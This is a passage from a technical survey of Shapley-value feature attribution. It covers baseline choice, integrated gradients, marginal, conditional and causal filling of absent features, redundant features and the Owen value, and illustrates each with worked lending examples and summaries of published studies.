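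$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores again add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients, so the score is zero whenever the distance is zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain why integrated gradients is a continuous counterpart of the Shapley value. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its explained value in one jump. Suppose we instead divide every feature's change into m small steps, treat each step as a player and average over random orders. As m grows, most orders move all the features at nearly the same rate, so the paths from the baseline x′ to the explained input x approach the straight line. For smooth models, the scores approach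 those of integrated gradients.

On the lender's model, Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients agree for every baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that the two methods agree for sums of smooth one-feature functions, for products of distinct features, and for combinations of these. They can differ for other interactions. For x1·x2² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 to each feature, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. With baseline (0, 1), both methods give 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. Here, changing the baseline changes the scores more than changing the method does.

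Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity when the model outputs the minimum of two inputs. With a zero baseline and the input (1, 2), x1 limits the output all along the line from the baseline to the input, so it gets the whole output of 1. If x1 rises to 3, x2 becomes the smaller value and gets the whole output of 2. The increase in x1 lowers its score from 1 to 0, even though it never lowers the model's output. Baseline Shapley splits the output equally in both cases, so the score of x1 rises from 0.5 to 1.

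Feng and colleagues also trained neural networks on simulated data and found that the differences between the two methods were not especially large. They recommend Baseline Shapley because it applies to more kinds of models, including trees, which integrated gradients can't handle because it requires a differentiable model. The review *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) reports that earlier regression studies found almost identical results from integrated gradients and SHAP-based methods with the same baseline. It also describes work in which the scores varied greatly from one baseline to another.

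### Reporting the baseline

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that scores should vary with the baseline, because each baseline defines a different question. They consider this dependence a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the resulting scores as the canonical ones.

Their survey ends with a ten-item reporting checklist. The third item is the baseline, for example a zero input, a mean, a blurred image or a paraphrase of a sentence. Researchers who average over baselines should give the distribution and the number of samples. Other items cover the output being explained, what counts as a feature and how the method represents an absent one. A reader could use this information to reproduce the scores and see which comparison they make, but would still have to judge whether that comparison was worth making. For example,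 a lender could state that its baseline matches every applicant's age, and its explanations would still be useless to the auditor.

### Whether a test can pick the baseline

Stiller and colleagues provide evidence against trying several baselines and keeping the one that does best on some measure of quality. They train a neural network to predict Shapley scores for models of physical systems, where the players are cells of a grid and the payoff is the model's prediction at one point. For two of these systems, flow through porous ground and the spread of a chemical through a material that absorbs it, they compare a baseline of zero with the mean of the explained input.

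They measure faithfulness by drawing 10,000 random coalitions and checking how well the members' scores add up to the change in output:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\big)^2}{\sum_S\big(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-m\big)^2}$$

Here m is the mean of v(S) − v(∅) over the sampled coalitions, and an R² of 1 means the scores predict every coalition's value exactly. The table gives the median R² of the method.

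| System | Number of cells | Zero baseline | Mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow through porous ground | 64 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| Flow through porous ground | 1,024 | 0.950 | 0.985 |
| Spreading chemical | 64 | 0.947 | 0.996 |
| Spreading chemical | 1,024 | 0.994 | 0.915 |

Stiller and colleagues conclude that the baseline has no meaningful influence on faithfulness. The differences aren't negligible, but neither baseline is consistently better, and for the spreading chemical the order reverses on the finer grid. The scores themselves, however, are very different. On the finer grid, the median correlation between the scores from the two baselines is −0.24 for the porous ground and −0.02 for the chemical. In an example from the porous ground, the zero baseline concentrates the credit in the cells around the point of interest, which control the flow into it, while the mean baseline spreads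 the credit over the whole field.

Both sets of scores can do well because the formula checks each set against the game v defined by its own baseline. In the lender example, baseline (0, 0) has an R² of 0.75 because the features interact. Baselines (0, 1) and (1, 0) both have an R² of 1, although they give all the credit to different features. Any baseline that differs from the explained input in only one feature gets an R² of 1, as long as changing that feature changes the output, because that feature accounts for the whole change. Choosing the baseline by R² would therefore favor trivial comparisons.

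Deletion tests also depend on the choice of baseline. They remove features in order of their scores, replacing each with a baseline value, and track how quickly the prediction changes. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) also question whether such measures predict usefulness to people. They compared eight Shapley variants, including zero and mean baselines, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but the standard measures poorly predicted how clear participants found the explanations. The explanations made participants more confident, but no variant made their decisions more accurate.

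Knowledge of the subject can still rule out some baselines without a faithfulness score. Stiller and colleagues advise against a baseline of zero for quantities such as density and permeability, for which zero isn't a valid value.

### One baseline, an average or several contrasts

Some applications have a natural baseline. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a person's heart signal at rest, which corresponds to a neutral physiological state. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026) explains models whose inputs are diagrams of the holes and connected pieces in a data set's shape. An empty diagram has no such features, so it is closer to true absence than a black image is. In cases like these, a single baseline is easy to defend, and readers know what the input is being compared with.

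Elsewhere the case for a particular baseline is weaker. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Baseline Shapley to financial language, using a baseline text to supply the absent parts. It justifies the method by its axioms, which support the method but give no reason to prefer one baseline text over another. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge that choosing and interpreting a baseline is extra work for the user and that sometimes no choice is compelling. They suggest using the averaged version then.

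Averaging over many baselines makes the scores depend less on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several such methods, including expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over baselines from the data. It also cites work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful scores than a zero baseline. But the user still has to choose the distribution of baselines. For a refused loan, averaging over all applicants answers a different question from averaging over only successful ones. Many of the comparisons may also use implausible inputs that mix features from two unrelated cases.

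Averaging scores across baselines can also hide differences between them. Suppose each room adds 3 to a house's predicted price, and we explain the prediction for a six-room house. The number of rooms scores +6 against a four-room baseline and −6 against an eight-room baseline. The average is 0, the same score that a feature with no effect would get.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, treat every set of scores as the answer to a contrastive question. The user first formulates the question by choosing one or more reference inputs, such as the successful applicants, then approximates the Shapley values of a separate game for each reference, and finally summarises the results. Existing methods take the mean, but keeping the games separate until the last step also lets the user report the spread or give different groups of references their own scores. For the six-room house,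 the user would report +6 and −6 side by side.

Reporting several contrasts gives the reader more to interpret, and someone has to decide which contrasts to include. A lender that wanted to play down the role of income could report only the scores for the baseline (1, 0), where income scores zero. Choosing the references before computing any scores would make this harder, as would letting the person who needs the explanation choose them. Merrick and Taly favour letting that person choose, since the references should come from the person's question.

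## Filling in absent features when features are correlated

Averaging over baselines from the data combines feature values from different cases. If the features are correlated, the combined record may describe a person who couldn't exist. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should use such records, and the choice can change the scores substantially.

### The two formulas

Let X be a case drawn at random from the data. Marginal filling uses the characteristic function

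$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

and conditional filling uses

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

The two formulas differ only in the condition after the bar, which restricts the average to cases that match the explained input on every present feature. Both give the same v(∅), the average output, and the same v(N), the output under study, so the two sets of scores have the same total. When the features are independent, the two formulas give the same values.

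Take the lender's model f = 2·x1 + x1·x2 again, with files that contain only applicants with both advantages and applicants with neither, in equal numbers. Conditional filling changes the earlier scores of 1.25 and 0.25 for the applicant at (1, 1):

| Filling | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
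| Conditional | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Under marginal filling, v({1}) is 2.5 because half the files have x2 = 1 and half have x2 = 0. Conditional filling uses only applicants with a steady income, all of whom have a good record, so v({1}) is 3. The two features then get equal scores, although the model gives no points for a good record on its own. Marginal filling gives the two features different scores, but it requires running the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), combinations that no applicant on file has.

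Some methods also ignore correlations among the absent features themselves. *The Explanation Game* describes one from 2016, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each absent feature separately. For the lender, this is the same as averaging over all four baselines, which gave 1.375 and 0.375.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Kumar and colleagues consider a model trained on three features, where x3 is always x1·x2. Suppose the input to be explained is (2, 3, 6). To compute v({1, 2}), marginal filling keeps the 2 and the 3 and takes x3 from other cases, which produces inputs such as (2, 3, −1). No real case can look like this, so the model learned nothing from the data about what to output there, yet the scores depend on that output.

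We can see the effect by comparing two simple models, one that returns x3 and one that returns x1·x2. They make the same prediction for every possible case. If x1 and x2 are independent and have mean 0, the scores at (2, 3, 6) are:

| Model | Filling | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | Marginal | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| x1·x2 | Marginal | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Either one | Conditional | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Conditional filling gives the two models the same scores because it only uses inputs on which they agree. x3 gets the most credit because the output can be worked out from x3 alone, while working it out without x3 takes both x1 and x2. The marginal scores correctly show which columns each model uses. An engineer about to delete a column needs to know that, but a scientist studying what predicts the outcome would get a different answer from each model.

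*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which x1 and x2 measure the same quantity in different units, so that x1 = 2·x2. The models 10·x1 + x2 and x1 + 19·x2 therefore always give the same output. For the input (2, 1), when both features have mean zero, marginal filling gives scores of 20 and 1 for the first model and 2 and 19 for the second. Zhao and colleagues count both results as errors because the two features carry the same information.

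Trained models can differ in this way too. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) compare two neural networks that use census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks make identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. Yet the overall marginal score for sex is zero in the second network, while the conditional scores are similar for both. When scores rely on unfamiliar inputs, someone can deliberately make them misrepresent a model.

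### Credit for features the model ignores

Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with two features, x and y, and three kinds of case, the first of which has a probability ε close to zero.

| Probability | x | y | f₁ = y² | f₂ = x | f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
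| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1 − ε)/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

For the model f₁ = y² and the input (5, 5), the output is 25 and the average output is about 2.5, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the features. Every case with x = 5 also has y = 5, so knowing either feature raises the expected output from 2.5 to 25, and then knowing the other adds nothing. Conditional filling therefore gives each feature half of the 22.5, or 11.25, even though x doesn't appear in the model. Marginal filling gives 0 to x and 22.5 to y.

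The Shapley axioms still hold for the value function v. Knowing x changes v because it reveals y, so x is not a dummy feature in v even though the model f ignores it. The dummy axiom fails only when it is read as a statement about f.

Sundararajan and Najmi also report a failure of linearity. They treat f₁ as a model of y alone and f₂ as a model of x alone, so y scores 22.5 for f₁ and 0 for f₂. For f₁ + f₂, the output is 30 and the average is about 3.5, and the difference is divided equally between x and y, giving each 13.25. The score of y for the sum is not the sum of its scores because the set of players has changed. If x and y are both players throughout, y scores 11.25 for f₁ and 2 for f₂, which add up to 13.25, as additivity for v requires. The problem still matters in practice because the trees in an ensemble may use different features. Sundararajan and Najmi saw large failures of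 linearity with just two trees of depth two.

Conditional filling can also violate demand monotonicity. Suppose the model is 100·x + y and the data contain the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal numbers. At (1, 0), y scores about 16.1, because the only case with y = 0 also has x = 1, which makes the output high. At (1, 1), y scores about −7.9. Raising y from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output by 1 but turns y's score negative, so a reader could easily conclude that y lowers the output.

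*The Explanation Game* shows how conditional filling could mislead someone checking a model for discrimination. A moving company's model recommends every male applicant and no others, and does not use lifting ability. In the data, 90% of applicants are male and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the model's output is 1, which is 0.1 above the average output. Conditional filling attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, as if the model used both. Marginal filling attributes the full 0.1 to sex.

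### Too few matching cases

Conditional filling needs cases that match the explained input on every present feature. If the features are continuous, the only match in the data may be the explained input itself. When each of its values is unique in the data, v(S) equals f(x) for every coalition except the empty one. The first feature to join then gets the whole difference between f(x) and the average prediction. Each feature is equally likely to join first, so all features get the same score, whatever the model is.

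Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional filling on a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten features. Their linear model used only three (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional filling gave all ten nonzero scores. If a tiny amount of noise were added to the data, making every value unique, all ten features would get identical scores. One remedy is to accept near matches, such as patients within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations on each present feature. The scores then depend on the tolerance, and Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to choose it.

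Zhao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two kinds of error. When few cases match, chance has a large effect on v, which they call observation bias. Looser matching, or an assumption about the shape of the data, reduces this error but may replace the true distribution with a wrong one, which they call structural bias. Assuming that the features are independent is an extreme case of structural bias. In this view, marginal filling is a poor estimate of conditional filling.

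We can also estimate v(S) by training a regression model to predict f(x) from the features in S. This works because v(S) is the conditional average of f given those features, which is the prediction that minimizes mean squared error. But each coalition needs its own regression, so ten features require 1,022 models, not counting the empty and full coalitions.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoid this training with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. It takes a new table as context and makes predictions without further training. Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between f(x) and the estimated v(S). Even perfect estimates would have some error on this measure, because the present features don't fully determine the output.

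The features in a data set of measurements of abalone, a shellfish, have an average correlation of 0.89. Assuming the features were independent gave an error of 8.68, compared with 1.17 for the best earlier method and about 1.14 for TabPFN. On a version of the data with one more feature, TabPFN took about 4 minutes and the best earlier method took about 12 hours, though they ran on different kinds of hardware. TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in jumps. On a wine data set, its error was at best 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separate random forests. Olsen and Christensen recommend using an estimator that resembles the model being explained.

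Better estimators help someone who has already decided on conditional filling, but even a perfect one would give 11.25 to the unused feature x.

### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal filling by separating the features of a real person from the inputs of a program. A real person's age and life stage change together, but a user can type a new age into the program and leave the life stage as it was. Marginal filling describes an experiment of this kind, which fixes the inputs in S and lets the others vary as they do in the data. In the notation of causal inference, do(X_S = x_S) means setting those inputs rather than observing them, and for the model's output Y,

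$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\big|\,do(X_S=x_S)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\big]$$

The right-hand side is marginal filling. The experiment requires no knowledge of how age affects life stage in the real world, because the only causes in it are the program's inputs. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition was wrong, and warn other researchers against trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distribution more accurately.

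Merrick and Taly agree. In *The Explanation Game*, they prove that marginal filling gives a feature the model doesn't use a score of zero, whichever distribution the substitute values come from. Changing such a feature never changes the output, so its score is zero against every baseline and therefore zero on average.

Frye and colleagues argue that explanations should stay on the data manifold, the region of possible inputs where real cases lie. They contend that if two models make the same predictions for every real case, both are equally biased and should get the same explanation. They also used survey data on drug use to test what conditional scores measure. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs, then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features. When they used Shapley values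 to divide these forests' accuracy among the features, the results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, averaged over the data. So conditional scores can indicate which features predict the outcome, even if a particular model makes little direct use of them.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gave the dispute its usual name. One of its experiments used gene-expression data, where many genes are correlated, to test how well the scores recover the genes that affect the outcome. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few features and drop others correlated with them. Conditional filling recovered more of the true genes than marginal filling because it also gave credit to genes the Lasso had dropped. But marginal filling did better with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, than with the Lasso. A scientist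 can therefore deal with correlation when choosing the model instead of when explaining it.

The paper's advice is still to be true to the model in most applications. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this advice assumes the model is what should be explained. Sarpong and Commey match the method to the purpose, with marginal filling for debugging and conditional filling for measuring how well features predict under the observed data. Discrimination is harder to match to one method. A ban on using sex as an input concerns which features the model uses, and marginal filling can show this. If the concern is that postcodes stand in for race, an auditor needs to know what information reaches the model through other features, and only conditional filling can credit a feature that the model doesn't use.

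Marginal filling is the more common choice in software. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, call it dominant in recent work and say that the most widely used packages rely on it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent versions of SHAP's algorithm for tree models use it by default, while the packages shapr and xplainfi offer conditional versions. Yet Olsen and Christensen (2026) describe the conditional definition as standard. If a paper reports "SHAP values" without naming the filling, readers cannot tell which one it used.

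### Causal filling

Marginal filling treats the present features as if they had no effect on the absent ones. Conditional filling adjusts the absent features for any correlation with the present ones, even when the absent feature is the cause and the present one is the effect. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, illustrate both problems with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is present, and the employee has a degree. Marginal filling draws age and seniority from all employees, which ignores the fact that a degree helps people reach senior posts. Conditional filling draws both from employees with degrees, which changes the typical age as well as the typical seniority, even though having a degree doesn't affect a person's age.

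The do-Shapley value lets seniority respond to the degree and leaves age alone. Its characteristic function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[Y\,\big|\,do(S=s)\big]$$

where s stands for the explained values of the features in S. This looks like the formula of Janzing and colleagues, but the intervention here is on the real features, with all their consequences for one another, instead of on the program's inputs.

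The lender's model shows how much the scores depend on the assumed causes. Suppose a steady income always produces a good repayment record. Setting income (x1) to 1 then also sets the record (x2) to 1, and the output is 3. Setting the record to 1 leaves income as it was, and the average output is 1.5. Income therefore scores 1.5 and the record scores 0. If the good record produced the income instead, income would score 0.5 and the record would score 1. If neither affected the other and both came from a shared cause such as family wealth, the scores would be the same as under marginal filling. The lender can't tell from its files which set of scores is right, because the files look the same in all three cases.

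Causal filling doesn't always avoid unfamiliar inputs either. If income causes the record, setting x2 to 1 for someone with no income gives the input (0, 1), which matches nobody in the data.

Researchers have proposed several causal versions of Shapley values, which require different amounts of causal knowledge. *Socioeconomic disparities and COVID-19* (2022) discusses causal Shapley values, which include a feature's indirect effects on the output as well as its direct effect. Marginal filling captures only direct effects, so it can miss a root cause that affects the output only through other features. Causal Shapley values require only a partial ordering of the causes, whereas the do-Shapley value requires the full graph of which feature affects which. The graph and the data must also determine every quantity in the do-Shapley calculation.

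Parafita and colleagues reduce the computation by training a single causal model, whereas earlier work had to derive a separate formula for each of up to 2^n coalitions. The user must still supply the causal graph. This may be reasonable for a well-understood process, but few people could confidently draw the graph for a table with dozens of loosely related columns.

### Enforcing known rules

Database designers often know some rules that connect the columns, even if nobody knows the whole distribution or the causes. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to exclude impossible records. In its main example, a model rejects a loan application from a self-employed 35-year-old whose life stage is "middle". Age determines life stage in this data set, but Kernel SHAP, which uses marginal filling, pairs the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant. It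 gives life stage a score of 0.23, the highest of any feature. RelShap also fills in values from other applicants, but if age is present it sets the life stage to match. Life stage then scores zero for this applicant, and age becomes the top feature. Lee and colleagues computed both sets of scores exactly, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference.

They also ran a controlled test with just age and life stage. For every possible applicant, their artificial model's output depends only on whether the applicant is over 50. For impossible combinations it adds an arbitrary amount that depends on the life stage. They compared how many coalitions broke the rule under each method:

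| Method | How it fills in absent features | Coalitions that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Marginal filling | 31.8% |
| Conditional SHAP | An estimated conditional distribution | 4.8% |
| ManifoldShap | Only inputs in an estimated region of realistic data | 5.1% |
| RelShap | Marginal filling restricted by the rule | 0% |

As the arbitrary amount grew, Kernel SHAP ranked life stage above age for more and more applicants. The two alternatives were less sensitive to the amount but still ranked life stage first for a substantial fraction of applicants. RelShap always ranked age first. Conditional SHAP ranked life stage first because of errors in estimating the distribution, since the true distribution gives impossible pairs of age and life stage a probability of zero.

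The test assumes that only possible applicants matter. On Janzing and colleagues' view, Kernel SHAP is right to credit the life stage, because the artificial model does read it. The results therefore favour RelShap for a user who wants to know how the model treats real applicants, but they don't settle which kind of explanation is better.

Impossible records are also common outside this test. Across nine data sets, standard methods broke at least one rule in an average of 64% to 93% of coalitions, depending on the estimator and which rules Lee and colleagues counted. Applying all the rules changed about one of the top three features in a typical explanation. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people find the new explanations more useful, and they warn that an automatic search for rules in a small data set can find false ones.

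RelShap also does not account for ordinary correlations. If most people with high incomes have large savings but a few don't, no rule connects the two columns, so the method can still pair a very high income with no savings.

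## Which features count as players and which coalitions are counted

Even before anyone fills in an absent feature, the scores depend on how many columns carry the same information. Adding an exact copy of one column to a data table can change the scores, including those of features unrelated to the copied one, even if the model's prediction stays the same for every real case. Some candidates, such as the kings on a chessboard, can't be players, but for most models the choice of players is open.

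### Adding a copy of a feature

Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have a steady income (A = 1) and are men (B = 1), so the model is f = A AND B. The two features are independent, and each equals 1 for half of all applicants. We want to explain the approval of a man with a steady income. Conditional filling averages the model's output over applicants who match the present features, which gives v(∅) = 1/4, v({A}) = v({B}) = 1/2, and v({A, B}) = 1. Either feature adds 1/4 if it joins first and 1/2 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 3/8.

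We now add a third player, C, for the applicant's title, which is "Mr" for every man and "Ms" for every woman. C is an exact copy of B, so whichever of the two joins later adds nothing.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B, C, A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, A, C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
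| Average | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Kumar and colleagues derive formulas that cover any model with a redundant feature of this kind. If Δ(i, S) is player i's marginal contribution to coalition S, then

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13\,\Delta(A,\emptyset)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(A,\{B,C\})=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac5{12}$$

$$\phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13\,\Delta(B,\emptyset)+\tfrac16\,\Delta(B,\{A\})=\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14+\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$$

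A joins before both copies, B and C, in a third of the orders. In the other two thirds, at least one copy has already joined, and one copy is as informative as two. B adds something only when it joins before C, either first or between A and C.

The copy raises A's score from 3/8 to 5/12. B and C (sex and title) together get 1/3, which is less than B got before the copy was added. The direction of the change depends on the model. If the lender approved anyone with either A or B, the copy would lower A's score from 1/8 to 1/12 and raise the total for B and C from 1/8 to 1/6. If the model simply added A and B, the copy would not change A's score.

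An auditor who lists income and sex as the players will report that they matter equally. An auditor who also lists title will report that sex matters less than half as much as income. Kumar and colleagues warn about this case, in which a sensitive feature (sex) is perfectly correlated with one that looks harmless (title). A lender could exploit it by adding more copies of the sex column. With eight copies, income scores 0.475 and sex about 0.03. The nine identical columns together score 0.275, well below the 0.375 that sex scored when it and income were the only players.

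Marginal filling doesn't remove the problem. If the model reads B and ignores C, marginal filling gives 3/8 to A, 3/8 to B and 0 to C, as if the copy weren't there. But a retrained model might compute A AND B AND C, which makes the same decision about every real applicant. Marginal filling then gives 1/3 to A and 5/24 each to B and C, so the copy now lowers A's score instead of raising it.

### Recording the same information differently

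A feature's score can also change when someone rewrites the other columns. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) uses a toy credit model in which x1 counts payments less than three months late, x2 counts payments more than three months late, and x3 is income. The model is σ(−10 + x1 + 2·x2 + x3), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The input being explained is (0, 40, 20), and the baseline is all zeros.

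Either x2 or x3 is enough to raise the output from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so each gets about 1/2, while x1 matches the baseline and gets 0. If the lender replaces x1 with the total number of late payments and rewrites the model as σ(−10 + total + x2 + x3), every applicant gets the same output as before. But this applicant's total is 40, so any one of the three features is now enough, and each gets about 1/3. The late-payment columns' combined share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and income's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

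Affine scale invariance does not apply here, because it covers changes of unit in one feature at a time and this change mixes two. Replacing a feature with a ratio can also change the scores. In a toy bankruptcy model, Chen and colleagues replace a company's retained earnings with the ratio of those earnings to its total assets. The combined Baseline Shapley score for assets and earnings drops from 0.66 to 0.50, although the model's outputs are the same.

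### The Owen value

One response is to specify which players belong together. A coalition structure assigns each player to exactly one group. For the lender, the natural structure is {A} and {B, C}. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a value for games with such groups. It divides the payoff in two stages.

In the first stage, the groups are the players and each gets its Shapley value. With two groups, the lender's game is the same as it was without the title, so {A} and {B, C} get 3/8 each. In the second stage, another game divides each group's share among its members. The value of a subset of members in this game is the share the group would have received if only those members had taken part. Either copy alone would have received 3/8, as much as both together, so B and C get 3/16 each.

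A single formula combines the two stages. Let the groups be G₁, …, G_m, let M be the set of their indices, and let player i belong to group G_j, which has g members. Then

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i(v)=\sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}}\;\sum_{T\subseteq G_j\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(m-|R|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(g-|T|-1)!}{g!}\Big[v(Q_R\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_R\cup T)\Big]$$

where Q_R contains all the players in the groups that R selects. The first fraction is the Shapley weight for a coalition of groups, and the second is the Shapley weight for a coalition within i's own group. Other groups are either wholly present or wholly absent.

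The Owen value averages only over joining orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. For the lender, this excludes the last two orders in the table (B, A, C and C, A, B), where income (A) arrives between the two copies. A adds 1/2 in both, which raised its average to 5/12. Over the other four orders, it averages 3/8.

The Owen value's restriction on coalitions becomes severe as the number of players grows. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1's Shapley value uses its marginal contributions to 32 coalitions, while its Owen value uses only 8 of them. Of the 720 orders in which the players can join, only 72 keep every group together.

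Somebody has to choose the partition, and a bad choice can do more harm than none:

| Groups | A (income) | B (sex) | C (title) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {A}, {B, C} | 3/8 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 7/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| {A, C}, {B} | 7/16 | 1/8 | 3/16 |

The first row is the ordinary Shapley value, which is the same as the Owen value when every player forms its own group. In the last two rows, B and C get different scores even though they are identical. A lender that wanted sex to look unimportant could group income with title, perhaps arguing that both come from the same form.

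The loss of symmetry also matters for features that aren't redundant. For the product x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each feature. Putting x2 and x3 in one group changes the scores to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The analyst's choice to group x2 and x3 therefore halves their importance relative to x1, even if they are separate facts about the applicant.

### Groups as single players

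An analyst who doesn't need a score for each column can stop after Owen's first stage, which gives each group a single score called the grouped Shapley value. Adding up the ordinary Shapley values of a group's columns isn't equivalent. For the lender, the ordinary values of sex and title add up to 1/3, while their grouped value is 3/8.

A group's score doesn't depend on how its columns record their information, because the columns are always present or absent together. In the late-payment example, the group scores 1/2 under both ways of counting.

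Chen and colleagues also show that summed scores can move in the wrong direction. In another toy model, two kinds of late payment raise the predicted risk and a third feature lowers it. When the first kind rises from 2 to 4, the summed Baseline Shapley score for late payments falls from 1.33 to 1.17. At the lower count, the third feature could cancel either kind of late payment on its own, so its score was −0.33. At the higher count, it can no longer cancel the first kind, and its score shrinks to −0.17. The total of all the scores stays at about 1, so the late payments' score falls as the third feature's score moves closer to zero. If the two kinds of late payment are treated as one player, their score is 1.00 in both cases.

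A similar reversal occurred in a model trained on a public credit data set. For one applicant, moving a single payment from the "30 to 59 days late" column to the "60 to 89 days late" column lowered the summed score for late payments under both Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients, but not under the Owen value.

Grouping also saves computing time. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) explains forecasts of hourly electricity load in part of Germany, each based on 2,184 input values. Sampling ten orders in which features join the coalition, each in both directions, with 100 substitutes for the absent features, takes 4,368,000 runs of the model. Putting the inputs into 13 groups reduces this to 26,000 runs, and cuts the time for one explanation from about eight minutes to under four seconds.

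Seven of those groups are the past seven days of load, while temperature, holidays and each of the other series form one group each. Hertel and colleagues use the Owen value in their own forecasting model to correct for this difference. It first treats past load as a single player, like temperature, and then splits that player's share among the seven days.

Naudot and colleagues caution that grouped scores under different partitions are not directly comparable, because each partition defines a different game. A group can also score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because it contains several features that each matter on their own.

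Shapley Sets groups features by how the model uses them, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the groups. It puts features in the same set when the model combines them in a way that no sum of separate terms can reproduce, and it gives each set one score. For 2·x1 + x1·x2 + x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the sets {x1, x2} and {x3} score 3 and 1, and no one has to divide the interaction between x1 and x2. But if all the features interact, they form one set, whose score is just the whole difference being explained. The method groups features by interaction, not by shared information, so for the lender's original rule it would put income with sex and leave the title out.

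### Nested regions of an image

A photograph has too many pixels for each to be a separate player in an exact calculation, and a fixed set of patches may cut across the object that the model recognises. SHAP's Partition Explainer uses a hierarchy. It splits the image into two rectangles, then splits each of those, and so on down to single pixels if the budget allows. It then applies Owen's idea at every level. Rashid and colleagues write the calculation as a recursion. If region T consists of two parts, T₁ and T₂, and pixel i is in T₁, then

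$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

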